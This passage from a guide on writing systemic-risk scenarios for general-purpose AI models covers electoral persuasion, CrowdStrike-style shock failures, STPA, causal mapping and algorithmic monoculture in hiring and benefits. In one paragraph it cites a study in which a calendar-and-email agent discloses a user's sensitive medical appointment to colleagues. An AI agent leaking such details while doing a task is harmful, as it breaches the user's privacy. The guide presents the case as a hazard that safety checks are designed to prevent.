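Several plausible reasons could explain this gap. Voters have limited attention and existing loyalties, and persuasive AI removes neither. Messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a dull argument that everybody reads has more effect than a brilliant one that few people read. AI may also replace other persuasion instead of adding to it. If a voter uses a chatbot instead of reading a misleading leaflet, the relevant effect is the difference between the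 two, and the chatbot could even be an improvement. If rival campaigns use equally good models, their efforts may largely cancel out.

The Strathclyde survey partly supports the sceptics. According to mitk.am, people who used AI for politics tended to be politically engaged and to trust traditional media, and checking facts was one of their main reasons for using it. Only 29% of respondents trusted chatbots as a source of political information. Voters who compare a chatbot's answer with the news are presumably harder to mislead than those who rely on the chatbot alone.

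Still, low trust protects people less than it might seem to, given that participants in the British study couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The lack of evidence from real elections is also hard to interpret, because any effects would be difficult to detect. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points on a party's share of the vote, so it could not detect the worked example's 0.8-point change in the vote margin, or the corrected change of 0.11 points. The International AI Safety Report, as Inside Privacy notes, also says that manipulative AI content can be difficult to detect in practice.

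On balance, the experiments show that a model arguing for one side in a long conversation can change opinions, and that a small part of the change lasts. They don't show that ordinary chatbot use has changed the result of an election. A provider should therefore start its range for the effect per person close to zero and avoid taking its central estimate directly from an experiment.

### The scenario written out

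With those corrections, the draft might read as follows. The country and the numbers are invented.

> In the ten months before a national election, 20% of a country's 50 million voters ask a chatbot or a voting-advice app about the parties. About half of them ask in the last month. Most of these chatbots and apps run on the provider's model. When users describe moderate views, the model recommends party B more often than their answers justify, an unintended effect of party B publishing more material online. A net 0% to 2% of all users switch to party B, with a central estimate of 0.3%. This moves up to 200,000 votes, most likely about 30,000, and changes the margin by up to twice as much. The provider treats the harm as serious if the margin could change by more than 100,000 votes, or if the model recommends any party at least five percentage points more often than an independent voting-advice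 tool does for the same answers.

The draft has two thresholds because a threshold based only on votes would depend on facts that the provider can't know before release, such as how many people will use the products. To check the threshold for recommendations, the provider needs only the model, a set of invented voters and a reference tool. This threshold would also catch a skew like the one in the Netherlands before anyone knew whether it had changed any votes. A provider could use it when defining a risk tier, as long as the provider can link the skew to a capability of the model.

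The independent tool could have its own bias, and people can reasonably disagree about which party fits a set of answers. Comparing the model with two or three tools from different organisations would help. If the tools' results differ by more than five points, the threshold is too strict.

Someone with the right data could also correct each entry in the draft. Usage logs would show when people ask, a small experiment in the country itself would narrow the range for switching, and past results would show how often elections there are close enough for 60,000 votes to matter. The draft leaves out possible slow changes, such as voters gradually losing trust in elections or the parties ceasing to publish clear programmes, because these need an accumulation scenario.

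### Election stress tests under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires large online services to assess systemic risks, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The Commission published guidelines on elections in March 2024. Regulators have also run stress tests before elections, in which platform staff practise responding to invented incidents.

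Such an exercise suits a sudden event, such as a fake video of a candidate that spreads two days before the vote. Participants can practise deciding whom to call, how fast to check the video and whether to remove it. With a slight skew in voting advice, there is never a moment when anyone has to respond, so an exercise built around incidents will miss it, even if the incidents are realistic.

Reports from actual elections also emphasise influence campaigns. Quaritsch found wide reporting of covert influence operations and other deceptive behaviour around the Romanian vote, Germany's federal election in February 2025 and Poland's presidential election in May 2025. But the public still knows too little about what happens on platforms around elections to judge whether the platforms' measures are sufficient. The DSA relies on platforms to assess themselves and share what they find, and the large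 American companies have been reluctant to cooperate. Influence campaigns may dominate the record partly because outsiders can sometimes find fake accounts, while only the company can see a pattern across millions of private conversations.

Chatbots are now coming under the same rules. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the Commission designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). It counts as a very large online search engine. Sources differ on when OpenAI must comply. Stanciuc gives the end of November, while Mast (2026, *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*) gives four months, which would mean the end of December. OpenAI will have to assess election risks for ChatGPT as a service under the DSA, as well as any it identifies for its models under the Code, and it would be wasteful to estimate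 exposure separately for each assessment.

The European Commission is also revising the guidelines. Its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* asks about measures that large platforms and search engines should take against risks from generative AI and information manipulation. The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026) dates the consultation's start to 10 November 2026 and says the draft draws on two years of experience with the DSA.

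A stress test could cover diffuse harm if the organisers replaced the incident with a series of figures. In an invented example, the participants are a model provider, a news site that uses the model and a regulator. In the first week, they learn that the model recommends party B to 27% of a fixed set of test voters, compared with 25% for an independent tool. The model's figure rises to 29% by the fourth week and 32% by the eighth, ten days before the election. The organisers ask each participant when they would have acted, what they would have changed, and whether they would have had the figures at all, since the news site, for example, may never have thought to collect them.

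## Writing a shock scenario for infrastructure failures

A shock scenario assumes a disturbance and traces how it spreads through systems that depend on each other. It suits sudden failures without an attacker (a cyberattack fits the actor-and-pathway format better). For a general-purpose model, the disturbance could be a faulty update, an outage at the provider, or an error that appears in many operators' tools at once. The faulty update has a well-documented precedent, although in ordinary security software.

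### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers from attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released an update that made Windows computers crash, and it withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The crashes disrupted airlines, banks, retailers and emergency services around the world. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update*, a report for the US Congress by Cho, Humphreys and colleagues (2024), cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

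A faulty file of detection rules written by engineers caused the CrowdStrike outage. These rules are separate from the AI models in CrowdStrike's software, so the outage was not an AI failure. It also does not appear to have been a cyberattack. The outage is evidence of how a fault in one shared product can reach many organisations, but not of how often AI models fail.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the fault to a new type of rule that had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, when the software supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and the earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in that field, and the software tried to read a value that did not exist. The program that checks new files had approved this one because it was also written to expect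 21 values. The rule type had passed a stress test in March and had worked in several releases since then, so a provider shouldn't rule out a faulty update just because its model has passed every test so far.

Withdrawing the update took little more than an hour, but recovery took days because staff often had to repair computers by hand. More than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was practically complete by 29 July. Some organisations took much longer than others. Most airlines were back to normal after the weekend, but Delta still cancelled at least 700 flights on Monday 22 July, according to press reports that Cho and colleagues cite.

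The effect on hospitals was much larger than the 1% figure suggests. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used repeated internet scans to see which hospital systems stopped responding. It found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours. The study covered only hospitals that use one company's health records software, and a scan can't show whether staff found a way to work without the missing system.

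Microsoft's David Weston attributed the broad impact of the outage to CrowdStrike's use by "enterprises that run many critical services" (Gately, 2024, *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices*). A model provider could seriously underestimate the impact of a failure if it looks only at its overall market share. A model that handles 1% of all chatbot conversations might still plan most of the maintenance for a country's electricity grids.

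Most of these organisations had outages at the same time because they used the same product. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a cascade, the disruption also reaches organisations that never used the product. For example, several of the largest US laboratory companies had delays in processing test results, which probably affected clinics whose own computers worked. A shock scenario usually starts with a common-cause failure, and the writer then considers whether a cascade follows.

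### Drafting the scenario

A writer can build the scenario in five steps:

1. **Map the dependencies.** List the operators that use the model, what they use it for, and who relies on those operators. Note whether each task would stop, slow down or carry on with worse results if the model failed.
2. **Assume a disturbance.** Choose one and fix its size and length. Its probability can wait, because the purpose at this stage is to find out what it would do.
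3. **Set buffers and thresholds.** A buffer is anything that keeps a service going for a while, such as batteries, stocks or spare staff. The threshold is the point at which the buffer is no longer enough.
4. **Trace the spread.** Go forward hour by hour and check which thresholds have been crossed. Then check whether any later failure makes an earlier one worse.
5. **Include recovery.** Estimate separately how long it takes to notice the fault, withdraw it and clear up the consequences.

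Recovery depends a lot on the kind of disturbance. Everybody notices at once when a model goes offline, and the harm depends mainly on whether staff can still do the work by hand. If the model gives bad advice instead, users may not notice for days because the tool still appears to work. Withdrawing a faulty model could be easier than repairing the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage if the model runs on the provider's own servers, but operators would still have to find and correct the decisions they had already made with its advice.

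Writers are likely to neglect the second half of step 4. Logan and colleagues give the example of a tsunami that destroys a bridge on the road to a hospital. The bridge also carries power lines to the depots that hold construction supplies. Without power, the depots can't supply the repair crews, so the bridge and the road to the hospital stay closed for longer. They think that risk assessments rarely go beyond direct damage or a simple cascade, and would therefore miss this loop. For each failure in the scenario, it helps to ask whether it would delay the repair of an earlier one.

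### When a power failure stops card payments

The following scenario and all its numbers are invented.

> Twenty companies of equal size run a country's local electricity grids. Some use the same general-purpose model to plan which lines to switch off for maintenance. After a routine update, the model misreads one field in the maintenance requests, and every company that uses it switches off lines that are in use. Each loses its whole network for six hours. Payment companies can move their work to data centres that still have power if no more than 30% of the grid is down. Above 30%, they need their batteries, which last four hours, and then card payments fail throughout the country.

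Card payments therefore fail if more than 30% of the grid is down for more than four hours.

If 25% of the grid companies use the model, five of them lose their networks. A quarter of the country has no electricity for six hours, but payment companies cope and the damage stays local. If 40% use the model, eight lose their networks, the batteries run out after four hours, and people can't pay by card even in the 60% of the country that never lost power. The same model, update and error cause both outages without an intruder, and the only difference is how many companies depend on the model.

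Other changes can also stop the failure from spreading:

| Version of the scenario | Companies using the model | Largest share of the grid down | Time above 30% | Do card payments fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower adoption | 5 of 20 | 25% | None | No |
| Higher adoption | 8 of 20 | 40% | 6 hours | Yes |
| Companies restore power in three hours | 8 of 20 | 40% | 3 hours | No |
| Staff at three companies catch the error | 8 of 20 | 25% | None | No |
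| The provider updates two companies first | 8 of 20 | 10% | None | No |

The last version resembles one of CrowdStrike's remedies, which is now to release this kind of content in stages and wait between them to see whether anything goes wrong. This only works if the fault appears during the wait. A model that misreads a field once a month could easily pass through every stage before anyone noticed.

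#### Why averages hide the danger

Suppose each update has a 2% chance of containing an error this serious. If eight companies use one model, the expected number of companies that go down is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 per update. If they use eight different models and all update on the same day, the expected number is also 0.16. A provider that reported only this average would see no difference between the two cases.

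But the chance that card payments fail is very different. It is 2% if all eight companies share one model, because they all fail together. If they use eight models whose errors are independent, at least seven would have to fail on the same day, which has a chance of about one in 100 billion. That second number is unrealistically low, because models from different providers may have learned from similar data or run in the same data centres. The comparison still shows why a provider should report the chance of a joint failure as well as the average number of failures.

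#### What counts as recovery

In the scenario, all the networks come back at the same moment. Suppose instead that power returns gradually, and the share of the grid that is down falls steadily from 40% to zero. If full recovery takes 12 hours, the share reaches 30% after three hours, and card payments survive. If full recovery takes 20 hours, the share stays above 30% for five hours, and card payments fail. The scenario therefore needs to state how long the share takes to fall below the threshold, which can be much shorter than the time to full recovery.

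A failure may also feed back into the one that caused it. If repair crews can't pay for fuel because card payments have failed, power will return later than planned. The writer then has to go through the hours again with a slower recovery and check whether this pushes another service over its threshold.

The result also depends on the 30% threshold, which is another estimate. If payment companies have only enough spare capacity to handle 20% of the grid being down, the failure spreads even in the version with lower adoption. If their engineers put the threshold somewhere between 20% and 35%, the writer should say that the damage stays local below 20%, spreads above 35%, and could go either way in between.

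### Learning thresholds from the operators

A good way to find buffers and thresholds is to ask many firms about the same shock and compare their answers, as financial supervisors do. In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to a sudden geopolitical crisis over ten business days. The exercise examined how the firms' reactions would affect each other, whereas a traditional stress test examines whether each bank would survive.

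The Bank gave every firm a day-by-day story and price movements for about 40 market variables. In the first round, firms calculated their losses and explained what they would do and why. The Bank added up their answers, estimated what firms outside the exercise would do, and looked for incompatible plans. In the second round, it discussed these conflicts with the firms, made parts of the scenario more severe based on their answers, and asked how their responses would change.

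The firms' reactions made the shock worse. Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion in margin calls, which are demands for extra cash or assets as security when prices move. They met most of their immediate needs by pledging assets, but some then sold assets quickly to rebuild their reserves. The UK government bond market largely coped, but in the sterling corporate bond market, so many firms wanted to sell at once that there weren't enough buyers, and prices had to fall sharply.

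The exercise also exposed a mistake that no firm could have found alone. Many firms planned to get through the crisis by borrowing more from banks against their government bonds. The banks had the capacity to lend, but generally said they would not provide extra loans at the start of such a crisis. Operators that share an AI model could easily have the same problem. If eight grid companies each plan to call the same emergency contractor when their planning tool fails, the contractor may have crews for only two of them.

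The Bank of England warns that the results are not a forecast. They depend on the firms' finances on 31 October 2023, some of which soon changed. Hedge funds, for example, were lending more cash than they borrowed in the market for loans against government bonds, but during 2024 they became large borrowers. The exercise is more reliable evidence of how firms would react to each other than of how much money would move.

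The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page describes a second exercise, launched in December 2025, on private markets. The design would transfer to AI fairly easily. A regulator could tell grid, hospital and payment companies that a widely used model has been giving wrong advice since nine o'clock on Monday, and ask what each would do hour by hour. It could then combine the answers, tell the companies which of their backup plans conflict, and run the scenario again. The companies would need to know their own buffers, but not how likely the error is.

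### When every part works

A stress test begins with something going wrong, but nothing is broken in the earlier example of companies that overload a shared supplier by following one model's scheduling advice. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in aviation and other high-risk fields, can find problems like this because it looks for instructions that are dangerous in their context. Older methods mostly treat an accident as a chain of broken parts and human errors.

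*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the four steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analysts first decide which losses matter, which conditions could lead to them, and which part of the system they can control. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, with instructions going down and feedback coming up. Next they look for "unsafe control actions". Giving an instruction can be unsafe, but so can withholding it, giving it too early or too late, or keeping it in force too long or not long enough. Finally, they ask what could lead to each unsafe action, such as missing feedback or a wrong idea of how the system works.

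Suppose the shared supplier is a repair contractor. The loss is interrupted power, hospital care or payments, and the dangerous condition is that the contractor has more urgent jobs than crews. Each company's planner controls its bookings. Booking a crew for Tuesday morning is safe unless all the other companies do it too. They all book that time because the model recommends it to everyone and the contractor doesn't tell customers how full it is. If the contractor published its free capacity, planners could avoid the clash without any change to the model.

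Testing the model on one company's request would reveal nothing wrong, because Tuesday morning is good advice for that company. The provider would have to submit requests from many invented companies and count how often the model recommends the same time.

CrowdStrike's checking program, with its assumption of 21 values, is an example of a wrong idea of how the system works.

#### STPA applied to AI

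Rismani and colleagues applied the method to a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that decides insulin doses, and tools that generate images from text. They found that the steps work for AI with some changes, one of which concerns who is in control. The sepsis system is meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to use it, it partly controls their decisions. Two grid companies that bought the same model should therefore have different diagrams if one lets planners ignore it and the other requires them to follow it.

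The researchers also found that an AI system can change through updates, retraining or wider use faster than the safeguards around it, a source of danger that traditional STPA doesn't usually consider. This suggests repeating the analysis after a major update, even if the operators haven't changed anything themselves.

None of the three systems is infrastructure. The lead author carried out the analyses, then checked the results against the literature and with experts. The study is good evidence that STPA can be applied to AI, but weaker evidence that it finds more dangers than other methods would.

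*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. An AI agent can read a calendar, change events and send emails. Its user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. The leak comes from combining the calendar and the email program, even though both work as they should and there is no attacker.

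The researchers used STPA to derive a rule that details of an event must be kept private from anyone not attending it, and proposed that separate software block emails that break the rule. They tested such rules in a mathematical model of the system. A checking program quickly found leaks when the rules were absent, but found none in any sequence of actions up to a certain length when they were present. These results are preliminary because the researchers had not yet built the blocking software.

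Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a narrow job because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for one that can do almost anything. For the same reason, the provider of a general-purpose model can run STPA only on particular uses, such as booking repair crews, and not on the model as a whole. The provider needs the dependency map to choose those uses well.

### Mapping causes and loops

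STPA works best when someone clearly controls something. It is less suited to public fear during an outage, which nobody controls and which can make matters much worse. In participatory causal mapping, people who know the system write down what could happen and draw arrows from causes to effects. Software can then search the map for loops.

In *Accounting for systemic risk in analysis of crisis scenarios*, Gonzalez, Abbas and Paulsen (2024) tried this on an official Norwegian scenario, using a program called Strategyfinder. In the scenario, all electronic communication in Norway fails for five days, and the authorities estimate that about 50 people die as a result. The cause is a cyberattack, but many of the effects would be similar if a faulty update had caused the outage.

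The researchers turned the text into a map of 43 numbered statements, such as "absence of telephony" and reduced opportunities for communication. Strategyfinder found no loops, meaning that no consequence in the official scenario as written made an earlier problem worse. Paulsen, the crisis manager of the municipality of Kristiansand, then added six arrows between existing statements. For example, frightened people who can't phone for help go looking for rescuers in person. This takes up the rescuers' time, so fewer people get help and more people become frightened.

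With the new arrows, the program found seven loops. Disruption of emergency services was in six of them and public fear was in five, so the researchers would deal with these two first.

The map is useful for asking better questions, but the number of loops doesn't mean much. The researchers expected loops and added arrows that produced them. The program ranks problems by how many loops they belong to, so a weak loop counts as much as a strong one. One loop links the disruption of emergency numbers and rescue networks to people being unable to call an ambulance in the normal way, which is nearly the same problem. The researchers also worked from a document, although the method is meant for a group of people who know different things about the system.

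Still, the original's lack of loops is a useful warning to anyone borrowing an official scenario. Gonzalez and colleagues also looked at a 2018 OECD review of national risk assessments in 20 countries and found that none of the assessments reported systemic risks.

Causal mapping and STPA work well together. A provider could spend a day drawing a map with a grid engineer, a payments specialist and an emergency planner, then use STPA on the two or three points with the most connections to find out who could act differently. It would still need figures from the operators to know that the batteries last four hours or that payments can continue after the loss of 30% of the grid.

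### Who can see the dependencies

One objection is that a model provider can't see who depends on its model. A grid company may buy its planning tool from a software company, which accesses the model through a cloud company. The provider sees only the cloud company's account. If the provider lets people download the model and run it themselves, it may see nothing. So it can't tell whether 25% or 40% of the grid companies use its model.

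This is a good objection to stating the percentage as fact, but less of a reason not to write the scenario. The provider can leave the percentage open and write that card payments are at risk if companies running more than 30% of the grid use the model. It then knows which figure to look for. It can also release updates in stages without knowing the figure, though it would need some idea of who its users are to avoid updating eight grid companies in the first stage.

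Several organisations each have part of the information:

| Who | What they can supply | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Direct customers, amount of use, times of updates | Operators that use the model through other companies |
| Software companies | Which model is in their product and who has bought it | Their competitors' products |
| Operators | Their buffers, backup plans and ability to work by hand | Other operators' backup plans |
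| Regulators | Combined answers from a whole sector | Sectors that they don't supervise |
| Outside researchers | Which services go offline at the same time | Which model a service uses, and errors that don't interrupt it |

Regulators are in the best position to combine this information. In the example, a regulator would need to ask only 20 companies which model their planning tool uses and what they would do if it gave wrong advice for four hours. Answers to the first question would settle whether the share is 25% or 40%, and answers to the second would show whether the companies were relying on the same contractor. Some companies would have to ask their software supplier first, which would itself be useful to know.

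A regulator also doesn't need answers from every firm. The firms in the Bank of England's exercise accounted for over 60% of turnover in the government bond market, and the Bank used other data to estimate the rest. It acknowledges that its sample contained mostly large firms and may have missed problems that affect small ones. This could matter more in infrastructure, where a small operator may be the only one serving a remote area.

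Researchers can sometimes measure failures from outside when no regulator collects the information. Tully and colleagues knew of no organisation that could monitor the availability of US hospital technology in near real time. They could measure the CrowdStrike outage only because they were already scanning hospital networks for signs of ransomware. Scans like these would detect an AI outage that took hospital services offline, but not a model that kept running and gave bad advice.

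Secrecy is a more difficult problem. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that governments may leave systemic risks out of their published assessments because the details are sensitive. A list of which grid companies depend on which model would interest an attacker, and the companies might not want competitors to see it. A regulator could keep the list and give the provider only the total. In the scenario above, the provider needs to know that the share is 40%, but not the names of the eight companies.

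Any such figure will also go out of date, probably faster than the hedge fund positions in the Bank's exercise. A software company can replace the model behind its product without its customers noticing. If it supplies three of the 20 grid companies, the switch could raise the share from 25% to 40% at once. The provider should ask for the figure again before each major update, and software companies should tell the regulator when they switch models.

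## Writing a scenario for fundamental rights at scale

A model that many organisations share can also harm one person repeatedly. The same model may assess someone for all ten jobs she applies for, and a benefit claimant may depend on it again when she appeals. An affected-person scenario follows such a person through the decisions that matter to her. This type of scenario suits harm to fundamental rights because every infringement, even an unintended one, has a victim.

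### Questions about the people affected

The writer begins with seven questions. The answers below are for the benefit offices example, in which a model's summaries omit helpful details more often for disabled applicants than for others. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which right? | Non-discrimination, and access to social assistance |
| Which group? | Disabled applicants, especially those with long medical reports |
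| Which decision? | A caseworker grants or refuses a benefit after reading the summary |
| How many people? | 1,400 wrong refusals a year, but fewer people if the same ones apply repeatedly |
| How serious is it? | Most lose a few hundred euros a month, and some lose their homes |
| How reversible is it? | The office can repay the money but can't return a home |
| What remedy is there? | An appeal, although the refusal letter doesn't mention the summary |

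The second answer is often too broad at first. If nearly all the omissions occur in long medical reports, a test on a random sample of disabled applicants' files could easily miss them. The third answer connects the model to the harm. A model that writes summaries doesn't refuse anybody, so the scenario has to continue until someone makes a decision.

### Gravity, numbers and reversibility

The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers governments and companies non-binding guidance on assessing such harm. In four steps, users look for risk factors in the system and its surroundings, consult people it might affect, assess the possible harms in detail, and plan how to prevent or remedy them. They can stop after the first step if the risk is low.

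HUDERIA divides the severity of a harm into three variables:

- **Scale**, or gravity, is how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it. Users should consider whether some people would suffer more than others from the same event.
- **Scope** is how many people the harm affects and for how long.
- **Reversibility** is how fully someone could restore those people to their earlier situation, and how much effort that would take.

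Probability is a fourth variable, which users estimate separately.

A misuse scenario depends heavily on the attacker's goals and abilities. Under HUDERIA's variables, however, a refusal that makes a family lose its home is equally grave whether the caseworker was prejudiced or the model left out a sentence.

Scope includes a group's "level of exposure", the proportion of its members whom the system harms. In the benefit offices, the system wrongly refuses 1,400 of 400,000 applications from disabled people, or 0.35%. But if 1,000 of those refusals went to the 5,000 applicants with one rare illness, that group's exposure would be 20%. A provider that reported only the 0.35% figure would hide a serious problem.

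The Council of Europe also suggests asking whether a system contributes to wider harm when it operates alongside others with a similar purpose. The model's provider can answer this better than a single benefit office can, at least if it knows who its customers are.

HUDERIA has two limitations for a model provider. Like STPA, it suits particular uses of a model better than the model as a whole, and it has no fixed numerical scale. Its examples include a "moderate" reach for a system that filters 10,000 job applicants a year, a "large" reach for one that covers 1.2 million insurance customers, and a "very large" reach for one that affects over 50 million people. Almost any popular general-purpose model would fall into the top category, so the provider should count the people affected by each use instead of the model's users.

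### Ten employers and one model

Suppose that 100,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified people who apply to it. These numbers are invented too. The employers make 100,000 wrongful rejections in total, whatever models they use.

If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all use one model that judges a person the same way every time, the chance is one in ten, and 10,000 people get no interview anywhere. A test of average error rates would give 10% in both cases.

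| Employers' models | Wrongful rejections per application | People rejected at least once | People rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models with independent errors | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Nine employers share a model, one has an independent model | 10% | 19% | 1 in 100 |
| Ten different models that misjudge similar people | 10% | 26% | About 1 in 73 |
| All ten employers share a model | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 |

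The shared model unfairly rejects fewer people than the independent ones, but each of them suffers far more harm. Most people can cope with one unfair rejection in ten job applications, but being unfairly rejected from all ten could leave someone unemployed for months without knowing why.

The third row shows that buying from different companies may not solve the problem. It assumes that 10% of applicants have unusual CVs, and that each model wrongly rejects 82% of these applicants and 2% of the others. Each model's average rate of wrongful rejection is still 10%, and the models' errors are independent for any given applicant. Even so, more than one applicant in a hundred is wrongly rejected everywhere, because all the models have high error rates on the same CVs.

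To detect this, a provider has to count errors per person as well as per application. It could give the model the same invented applicants under the instructions of ten different employers and count the applicants it rejects all ten times. Real employers will word their instructions differently, and a language model may not answer the same way twice, so the result will probably lie between the first and last rows.

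### Evidence from hiring

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", and the tendency of the same people to lose out everywhere "outcome homogenisation". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of both in real hiring. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants with online games, covering about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

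For each position, pymetrics trained a model on how the employer's current staff played the games, then used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. On average, 41.8% of applications received no recommendation. The researchers count these as rejections because employers with thousands of applications are unlikely to look at those applicants again.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. Four independent decisions at the average rejection rate would have rejected only about 3% from all four. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. The researchers' own comparison, which uses each position's rejection rate, also showed more people rejected for every position than independent decisions would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models scored the same results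 each time.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants who failed everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. They take this as a sign that the pattern in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison is weakened by the experiment's design, which made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would fail everywhere even if human recruiters judged them separately. Their study has no independent measure of ability, so it can't show how many of the rejections were wrong.

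Its findings on race are a clearer example of an average hiding a harm. Under a US rule of thumb, a selection process deserves scrutiny if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes this test. But 10.6% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. A scenario about discrimination should therefore specify the decision for which the provider will compare groups' outcomes, such as selection for a single position.

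The pymetrics models were purpose-built and used games, so they reveal little about how a general-purpose model would read CVs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models, many of them now outdated. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

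The researchers then had 20 language models rate real CVs and simulated a market in which each employer interviewed its top-rated quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, the share would have been about 0.3%. Some of the 20% were probably poor candidates, and all the employers were filling the same kind of job, so the result is not an estimate of how many applicants were wrongly excluded. But it suggests the third row of the table is more realistic than the first.

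How employers adapt a model also affects whether they make the same errors. An earlier paper, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022), reports that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to their own tasks, had mixed effects, which depended heavily on the method of adaptation. A provider should therefore test several typical set-ups before assuming that its customers' errors coincide.

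### Does a shared model exclude more people?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, described a common concern that applicants could be locked out of a market if every employer used the same algorithm. Raghavan has since become one of the concern's main critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one however employers choose. With 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people miss out. Also, even if two employers use the same ranking, a candidate rejected by the first may be the best one left for the second.

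They illustrate this with three candidates and two jobs. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether the ranking is shared (two of the six possible rankings) or separate for each job (12 of the 36 possible pairs). They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm produces all the decisions.

In their simulations, Kim and colleagues also found some advantages for applicants. When every employer used the same model, applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they preferred. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random. A shared model could therefore help people who have little time to apply. Employers did worse because they hired fewer of the applicants whom human raters had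 judged best.

This is a strong objection to a scenario in which a shared model raises unemployment. In the worked example, other people would presumably fill the jobs that the 10,000 rejected applicants didn't get. The writer should therefore describe the harm as repeated wrongful exclusion of the same people, rather than adding 10,000 to the unemployment figures.

The objection is much weaker for benefits, because everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to them, and wrongly refusing one person doesn't give the money to somebody else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, a person would be less likely to get a job when the employers all shared an algorithm. They consider a fixed score unrealistic for hiring, but benefits work roughly that way. Someone who applies for disability, housing and childcare support could be refused all three because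 one model keeps missing the same medical report.

### What the Dutch benefits scandal adds

A scenario about a faulty model can easily overstate the model's share of the blame. Writers can check for this by comparing their scenario with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded money back from them, often a whole year's benefit because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

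An algorithm played a limited role. From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to select applications for officials to check. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which was discriminatory and exposed some parents to checks that others avoided. Other parents came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childminding agency. The amount parents had to repay came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law, which officials applied and the courts upheld for years, and not from the model. The model was built for this one task, and no general-purpose model was involved.

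Much of the harm would still have happened without the algorithm, but a rule that made repayments proportionate to the error would have prevented a lot of it. A realistic scenario therefore has to include the rules that turn a small error into a large loss and the institutions that could have stopped it.

Remedies need particular attention because they can fail for the same reason as the first decision. Suppose the benefit offices wrongly refuse 1,400 people, and 420 of them appeal. If the appeal staff read the full files and correct 80% of the errors, 336 people get their benefit. If they read the same faulty summary and correct only 10%, 42 people do. In the second case the offices still have an appeals procedure, but it corrects only 3% of the wrongful refusals. The low number of successful appeals could even make the model look accurate.

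With these additions, the scenario might read as follows. The numbers are again invented.

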